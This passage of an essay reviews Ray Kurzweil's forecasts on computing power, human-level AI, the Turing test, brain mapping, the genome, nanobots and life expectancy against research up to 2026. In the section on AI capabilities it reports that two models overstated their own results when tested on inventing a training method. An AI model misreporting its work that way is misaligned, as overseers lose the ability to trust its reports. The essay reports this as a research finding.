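The best recent figures cover only AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to January 2026. One H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so the total was about 3 × 10^22. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that 8-bit capacity has been growing by a factor of 2.6 a year. At that rate, the total would reach nearly 8 × 10^22 by the end of 2026, and Kurzweil's figure for humanity would still be about 1,300 times larger.

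If capacity keeps growing at that rate, the crossover will come in 2034, about four years later than forecast. Multiplying Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain by the talk's figure of ten billion people gives other dates.

| Calculations per second in one brain | In all brains | Crossover at 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^23 | 2027 |
| 10^15 | 10^25 | 2032 |
| About 10^16 (the talk) | 10^26 | 2034 |
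| 10^17 | 10^27 | 2036 |

A ten-thousand-fold uncertainty in the estimate for the brain therefore moves the date by less than ten years. Counting phones, laptops and game consoles would raise the total for machines, but doubling that total would bring the date forward by only about nine months.

The assumption of steady growth is much less secure. Epoch AI estimates that the 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts. Reaching 10^26 takes about 3,400 times as much computing. Even if chips became 40% more efficient every year until 2034, the chips needed would draw about two terawatts, more than half of the world's current electricity generation. Growth has already slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.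 A crossover in the later 2030s seems more likely on the talk's figures.

Operations per second are also a poor guide to how much work a machine does. Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times in the same year, nearly twice as much as raw 8-bit computing. Li and Bye estimate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, enough to work more hours than all American knowledge workers. Machines could therefore match the hours of a large workforce years before they match humanity's 10^26 operations per second.

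### What AI can do in late 2026

Kurzweil's most important forecast, human-level AI within 30 years, was for 2031 or 2032. AI is already ahead of that schedule in mathematics. In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes six papers from early December in which an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a major conjecture about four-dimensional shapes.

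AI also does software work that would occupy a skilled team for months. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked out the weaknesses from repairs that hadn't yet reached users.

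Research is harder for AI. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of jobs that involved writing the code that serves models to users. Original ideas seem to be harder still. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results.

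The forecast is on course. The talk predicts intelligence "comparable to human intelligence", and a system that can help settle a famous conjecture but fails at half of an ordinary afternoon's research tasks doesn't yet fully meet that description. But the success rate on those tasks doubled in seven months and five years remain, so the forecast looks more likely to come true early than late. Kurzweil has since set a much higher standard. *Ray Kurzweil*, a set of transcripts on the website LifeArchitect.ai, includes an October 2024 interview in which he says that human-level AI must match any person at whatever that person does best. He expects AI to meet this standard by 2029.

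### A different route

Kurzweil expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, but engineers built the systems of 2026 by training large neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text. After each guess, the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make a better guess more likely. More training follows on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The early designers of neural networks took some inspiration from neurons, but detailed maps of brain regions played almost no part in building these systems.

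The date may turn out right even though Kurzweil's reason for it was mostly wrong. He still deserves some credit for rejecting hand-written rules and for expecting machines to share what they had learned. AI companies train a model once, over weeks or months, and run copies of it for millions of people.

Kurzweil's $1,000 milestone turned out not to matter much, because it refers to the cost of hardware for running a mind, and training has been the expensive part. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that took about a billion times more computing to train than it uses to classify one picture. Laboratories spent far more than $1,000 on training and then shared the result among millions of users, so nobody had to wait for cheap personal machines.

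Some of the conceptual advances that McCarthy thought necessary did come. The most important was probably the transformer, a network design published by Google researchers in 2017 that lets a model relate every word in a passage to every other. It is hard to see how the methods of 2002 could have achieved as much, even on today's chips. But new ideas mattered less, compared with hardware, than McCarthy's remark suggests. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halved the computing a language model needs for a given performance about every eight months, but credited most of the improvement since 2012 to the use of more computing.

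Kurzweil was right that hardware would largely set the pace, though ideas were also missing, as McCarthy said. Nobody in 2002 had good evidence that one general method would keep improving as it grew. Kurzweil was therefore more confident in a date than he had grounds to be, and some of his forecast's success is luck.

### Passing for human

The talk predicts that by 2030 artificial people will be as convincing as real ones. For short written conversations, this has happened. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), ran a version of the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Nearly 300 students and online workers played about a thousand rounds. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act as a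 shy young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. Without those detailed instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

In 2002, Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether, by 2029, a machine would pass a harder test than the five-minute one. Three judges interview the machine and three people in writing for two hours each. The machine has to convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it as at least as human as two of the three people. Kurzweil expected the machine to need greater than human intelligence, because it has to defend an invented life story while the people only have to remember their own. He also said it would have to hide its abilities, since solving any mathematics problem instantly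 would give it away. The bet has three years left, and Kurzweil is now more likely to win than Kapor.

Kurzweil's prediction that no test would settle whether such machines are conscious has held up well. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up a list of fourteen possible signs of consciousness, based on scientific theories. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which many philosophers deny. A chatbot's statements about its own feelings are also little help, because companies train their models in how to talk about them.

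### Whether a company can stop

Kurzweil said that no company, Sun Microsystems included, could stop building more powerful computers and stay in business. An apparent counterexample came in September 2026, when OpenAI dropped the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend.

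OpenAI held back a finished product for safety and is still in business, so a leading company can do that. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month after the date it had planned for the shelved model. Kurzweil was talking about giving up the development of more powerful machines, which OpenAI never did. To test his claim, a leading company would have to stop for years while its rivals carried on, and none has tried. Sun kept building faster computers and still lost its independence when Oracle bought it in 2010.

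### Kurzweil's wider record

Kurzweil's reputation for accuracy comes partly from his own assessments. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 127 of them, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* independently, and they rated only about two-fifths true or weakly true. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. The volunteers rated more than half of them plainly false and about a quarter true or weakly true.

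Some of this depends on how strictly the predictions are scored, since one that comes true two years late can count as a hit or a miss. Even so, a forecaster with that record doesn't deserve much trust on any single date. His date for human-level AI has held up much better than his average prediction. In a March 2025 speech in *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalled a conference at Stanford in 2000 where about 80% of several hundred AI experts agreed that human-level AI would come, but thought it would take a hundred years. That is his own recollection, but their estimate now looks far worse than his.

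In the same speech Kurzweil again predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, though he now called the 2045 date "a conservative estimate". He still does not expect the runaway that Vinge and Yudkowsky had in mind. When an interviewer asked him in October 2024 whether self-improving AI would cause an intelligence explosion, he said it would not and that growth would stay exponential.

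## How the forecasts about the brain, nanobots and medicine have fared

### The map of the brain

Kurzweil expected a complete map of the human brain by 2031 or 2032, with mathematical models of every region. The largest complete brain map so far is of a fruit fly's brain.

A connectome is a map of neurons and their connections. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and use AI to follow each neuron from one slice to the next. People then correct the mistakes. Biologists published the first connectome, of a worm with about 300 neurons, in 1986 after 15 years of work. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of an adult female fruit fly. In September 2026 an international group published a map of the brain and nerve cord of a male fly,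 which *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes as the largest brain map yet by number of neurons. The project took 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* by MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that helped to lead it.

Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammal brains. In *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), Bae, Baptiste and colleagues reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain. Their software found 524 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another, but people had corrected the axons, or output fibres, of only 1,433 neurons. One axon needs between 100 and 1,000 corrections, and a full-time worker makes about 500 a week.

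The table compares these maps with a human brain of 86 billion neurons and, by Kurzweil's figure, a hundred trillion connections.

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Share of human neurons | Share of human connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female fruit fly brain, 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million | 1 in 620,000 | 1 in 1.8 million |
| Male fruit fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 | 125 million | 1 in 520,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
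| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | 84,035 | 524 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 190,000 |

Researchers have also imaged a cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain. People had fully checked only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000 neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

The number of mapped neurons must double 19 times to get from the male fly to a human. The largest map in 2020 covered half a fly brain, with 25,000 neurons, so the number has doubled about every 2.2 years since. At that pace, a map of a human brain would be finished around 2068. If the number doubled every year, the rate Kurzweil usually assumes, the map would be finished in 2045. To meet his deadline, the number would have to double about every three months. The trend is only a rough guide, because researchers move from one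 species to the next in large jumps.

AI is taking over much of the tracing and checking, but people still have to cut and photograph the tissue. Five microscopes took about six months to image the mouse sample and would need some 600,000 years to image a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron, down from $16,500 for the worm. Even at $100 per neuron, a human map would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are much larger than a fish's. Faster imaging methods exist, but researchers have not yet shown that these methods can resolve every synapse across a whole mammal's brain. The forecast of a complete map will almost certainly fail.

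### From a map to a working model

Even a finished map would not be a model of how the brain works. Electron microscope images show where synapses are, but very little about the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly each one acts. Neurons also respond to chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue, and they change their connections as the animal learns.

The worm is the best test, because biologists have known its wiring for forty years. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used light to activate neurons one at a time and watched how the rest responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because many travelled outside the synapses. Two recent models each reproduce only part of what the worm does. One simulates its zigzag crawl, and the other, which was trained on recordings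 of 284 worms, can predict their neural activity for about 20 seconds.

Models based on the fly's connectome have done better in some cases, correctly predicting how some neurons respond during feeding and grooming. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a simulated fly walking under the control of a simulated brain. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) calls the simulation a work in progress. Eon had used machine learning to connect the brain model to the body, and the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga told the news site The Transmitter that any random network connected in the same way might also have made the body walk. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, largely agreed that the simulation was not a full copy of a fly.

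To find out what the wiring does, researchers have to record neurons at work. In a 2005 interview quoted by Econlib (2005), Kurzweil claimed that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data captured per second in recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. No one has yet recorded every spike from even 90% of any animal's neurons at once. In people, researchers can record individual neurons only in tiny areas, usually during medical treatment.

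In the same interview Kurzweil expected effective models of the brain by the mid-2020s, several years earlier than in the talk. He also said that models existed for "a couple dozen regions", whereas in the talk he had said several dozen. He gave no count that could be used to measure progress from year to year. When *Scientific American* doubted his plans for reverse-engineering the brain, Kurzweil (2003), in *Planning A Head*, replied that scientists tend to look only one generation of technology ahead, while the next three decades would bring roughly a dozen. He may be right about scientists, but that does not show that a dozen generations would be enough to reverse-engineer the brain.

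Researchers might get useful models sooner without mapping the brain's wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data still to be collected over five years, so the data alone would not be complete until around Kurzweil's deadline. Such a model might predict brain activity well without working as the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the problem to training a language model on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up.

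### The genome argument

Kurzweil argues that the brain is simple enough to copy partly because the genome is small. He says in the talk that it compresses to 23 million bytes, a small fraction of the size of Microsoft Word. The genome has about three billion letters of four kinds, so each letter takes two bits. That makes six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, so Kurzweil's figure requires compression of about 33 to 1.

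Compression programs cannot shrink the genome nearly that much. The best ones designed for DNA need about 1.6 bits per letter, which brings the genome down to around 600 million bytes. Kurzweil pointed to the genome's repetitions, such as a sequence called Alu, which he said occurs 300,000 times. Alu actually occurs more than a million times and makes up about a tenth of the genome. But the copies have been mutating separately for millions of years, so a compression program has to store their differences.

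The figure becomes more reasonable if one leaves out DNA that has no function. Biologists can estimate the useful share by looking for sequences that natural selection has protected from change. Chris Rands and colleagues estimated it at 8.2% in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014), and a 2023 comparison of 240 mammals by the Zoonomia project gave at least 10.7%. These shares amount to 60 to 80 million bytes, or about 50 to 65 million after compression. By 2010 Kurzweil was using 50 million bytes for the genome and half of that for the brain, so his later estimate was fairly good.

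An error of a factor of three hardly matters to the argument, because listing the target of each of a hundred trillion connections would take about 450 trillion bytes, some 600,000 times the size of the whole uncompressed genome. The genome therefore can't specify the wiring connection by connection. Kurzweil says in the talk that the genome sets up a process with a lot of randomness, and that experience then strengthens some connections and removes others.

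The argument attracted little notice until August 2010, when Kurzweil repeated it at the Singularity Summit conference. The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) recounts how a press summary of the 2010 talk started a dispute between Kurzweil and PZ Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris. According to the summary, Kurzweil thought that researchers could reverse-engineer the brain within ten years and that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate it.

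Myers replied in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome contains instructions for making proteins and for when to make them, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as billions of cells interact with one another and their surroundings, so a programmer would have to simulate that whole development to get from the genome to a brain. Myers's examples included RHEB, a protein only 184 amino acids long. Its sequence alone did not reveal its role, so biologists worked out what it does by changing it and measuring the effect on other proteins.

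Kurzweil answered that he had said two decades, and that he had never proposed to build a brain by decoding the genome, but had used the genome's size as an upper bound on the complexity of the brain's design. He added that the brain is highly repetitive. The cerebellum, for instance, repeats one module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, rejected the bound too, arguing that the number of transistors in a processor doesn't limit the complexity of the software it can run, and that similar-looking neurons differ in ways the genome does not specify.

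Myers's processor comparison applies best to what a brain learns, and Kurzweil had allowed for that by saying that a new machine would need an education. Kurzweil's bound is reasonable for the brain's initial design, provided one already has a cell, or a simulation of one, that can carry out the genome's instructions. But a short description can be very hard to find. An encryption key may be only 32 bytes long, and nobody can guess it. Kurzweil needed the size of the genome to support a date, but it gives no indication of how long reverse-engineering the brain will take.

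Myers was too pessimistic about one part of the problem, protein folding. He said biologists could not yet predict how a protein folds from its sequence, but in 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that for single proteins by learning from the known structures of many others.

### Nanobots

Kurzweil says in the talk that experiments in animals had already demonstrated the "basic feasibility" of nanobots in the brain. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* describes the kind of evidence he had in mind. Researchers at a Max Planck Institute had built transistors that could detect neurons firing and make them fire, and had used a computer to control a leech's movements. This was two-way communication with neurons, but the transistors sat on a chip, whereas nanobots would travel through the bloodstream.

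The closest device so far came from Deblina Sarkar's group at MIT, in *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation* (2025). The researchers attached tiny solar cells to monocytes, a type of white blood cell that moves towards inflammation. They injected the hybrids into the veins of mice whose brains they had inflamed at a chosen spot. The monocytes carried the electronics across the blood–brain barrier, and near-infrared light from outside the skull then made the devices stimulate nearby neurons. The devices can't record, compute or steer, and the light switches on every device it reaches at the same time.

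Engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan have built the smallest robots that can sense, compute and move by themselves. Maya Lassiter and colleagues describe them in *Microscopic robots that sense, think, act, and compute* (2025). Each robot swims by pushing charged particles through the surrounding liquid, measures temperature, and reports the result by wiggling in a code that a person can read through a microscope. Its volume is about 30,000 times that of a red blood cell, so it could not fit through a capillary.

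The implants people already use are far larger. Synchron's Stentrode is a mesh tube that surgeons pass up through a vein in the neck and leave in a large vein beside the brain. Neuralink's implant has more electrodes, but a surgeon has to open the skull so that a robot can sew its threads into the brain.

| Device | Size | Power | Contacts with the brain | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT's cell-carried electronics | about 0.01 mm across | light through the skull | one per device, stimulation only | mice |
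| Pennsylvania–Michigan robot | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.05 mm | light, about 75 nanowatts | none | liquid in a laboratory |
| Stentrode | about 4 cm long | through the skin of the chest | 16, recording only | people |
| Neuralink | coin-sized, with 64 threads | rechargeable battery | 1,024, used for recording | people |

Kurzweil wanted billions of contacts that work in both directions. Going from Neuralink's 1,024 to a billion would take 20 doublings. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and several thousand by 2025, which is roughly a doubling every five years. At that pace, 20 doublings would take a century. Heat would also be a problem, because a billion devices that each used as much power as the Pennsylvania–Michigan robot would release 75 watts, and the whole brain runs on about 20. Nanobots would have to be far smaller and far more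 efficient than that robot, and the devices of 2026 give no reason to expect them within a decade or two.

### Implants in 2001

Kurzweil also described two implants as current technology, and he was wrong about both. He said that a new generation of cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, would offer "a thousand points of frequency resolution" and let deaf people hear music for the first time. The implants of 2001 had between 12 and 22 electrodes, and most still do. Some models steer current between neighbouring electrodes to create about 120 intermediate pitches, but the current spreads through the fluid of the inner ear, so many users benefit from only about eight separate channels. That is often enough to follow speech in a quiet room, but many users still find music disappointing.

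Kurzweil said an implant for Parkinson's disease replaces the cortical neurons that the disease destroys. The neurons whose death causes the main movement symptoms are in the midbrain, not the cortex, and the implant doesn't replace them. It sends electrical pulses into another part of the movement circuit to disrupt abnormal activity there. Patients often move much better, but the disease continues to kill cells. A newer two-way version, which American regulators approved in February 2025, also measures brain signals and adjusts its pulses in response, although it has only a handful of contacts.

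### Cells made to order

Kurzweil's best medical forecast was that scientists would make any kind of cell they needed from a patient's skin, without using an embryo. He imagined adding a mixture of proteins to a skin cell to return it to an early state, and he thought this would avoid the controversy over embryo research. In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka at Kyoto University did nearly the same thing in mice, using four genes to turn skin cells into stem cells that could become any tissue in the body. They did it with human cells the following year, and by 2009 other groups had done it with proteins alone.

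Kurzweil's claim that no ethical debate had delayed such work by even a week stopped being true within a few months. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to existing embryonic stem cell lines, a restriction that lasted until 2009. Kurzweil was right that scientists would find ways around such obstacles. Researchers continued with private and state money, and the restriction made alternatives such as Yamanaka's more attractive.

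Treatments took longer. A Chinese team reported in 2024 that a woman with type 1 diabetes had gone a year without insulin injections after receiving cells made from her own tissue. In a Kyoto trial published in 2025, surgeons placed new dopamine-producing cells in the brains of seven people with Parkinson's disease. The researchers assessed movement in six of them, and four improved. In early 2026 Japan conditionally approved that treatment, along with patches of heart muscle for people with severe heart disease. Both treatments use reprogrammed cells. Their trials were very small, and the companies must collect more evidence to keep the approvals.

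The heart patches are very different from the injections of young heart cells that Kurzweil described. Surgeons have to attach the patches to the outside of the heart, and the cells come from a donor. Cells injected into a vein tend to get stuck in the lungs. Kurzweil also never explained in the talk how the old heart cells would leave to make room for the new ones.

### Life expectancy

Kurzweil predicted that by 2011 or 2012 life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. American life expectancy was about 77.0 years in 2001 and 78.7 in 2011, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. That is a rise of about 62 days a year, roughly a sixth of the pace he predicted. It barely changed between 2011 and 2019, and the pandemic then brought it down to 76.4 in 2021. It rose by 1.1 years in 2022, but only because fewer people were dying of COVID-19. In 2024 it reached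 a record of 79.0, so the average gain since 2001 was about a month a year.

Kurzweil's starting figure was already too high for the United States. Life expectancy there rose by an average of 108 days a year over the twentieth century, which fits his "over a hundred days", but by only about 50 days a year in the 1990s. Gains slowed because most of the early ones came from saving children, and a child who survives an infection may live another 70 years. An older person who survives one disease soon faces another, so even a cure for every cancer would add only about three years. Worldwide, gains did keep up with his starting figure for a time. According to the World Health Organization, global life expectancy rose from 66.8 years in 2000 to 73.1 in 2019, about 120 days a year, as poorer countries caught up.

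In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined the prospects for much longer lives, using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with especially long-lived populations. They defined radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of three years per decade, or about 110 days a year, which is far less than Kurzweil predicted. Overall, gains had slowed since 1990. The researchers concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 in this century unless medicine can slow ageing.

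Kurzweil is counting on that exception, and past death rates can't rule it out. In January 2026 American regulators allowed Life Biosciences to start testing three of Yamanaka's four genes in people with damaged optic nerves. The company hopes the genes will make old cells behave like young ones. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil says that the most diligent people will start gaining more than a year of life expectancy per year around 2030, nearly two decades later than he said in the talk. He expects AI to find the treatments. AI may well speed up their discovery, but doctors have to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment extends life, which leaves very little time before 2030.
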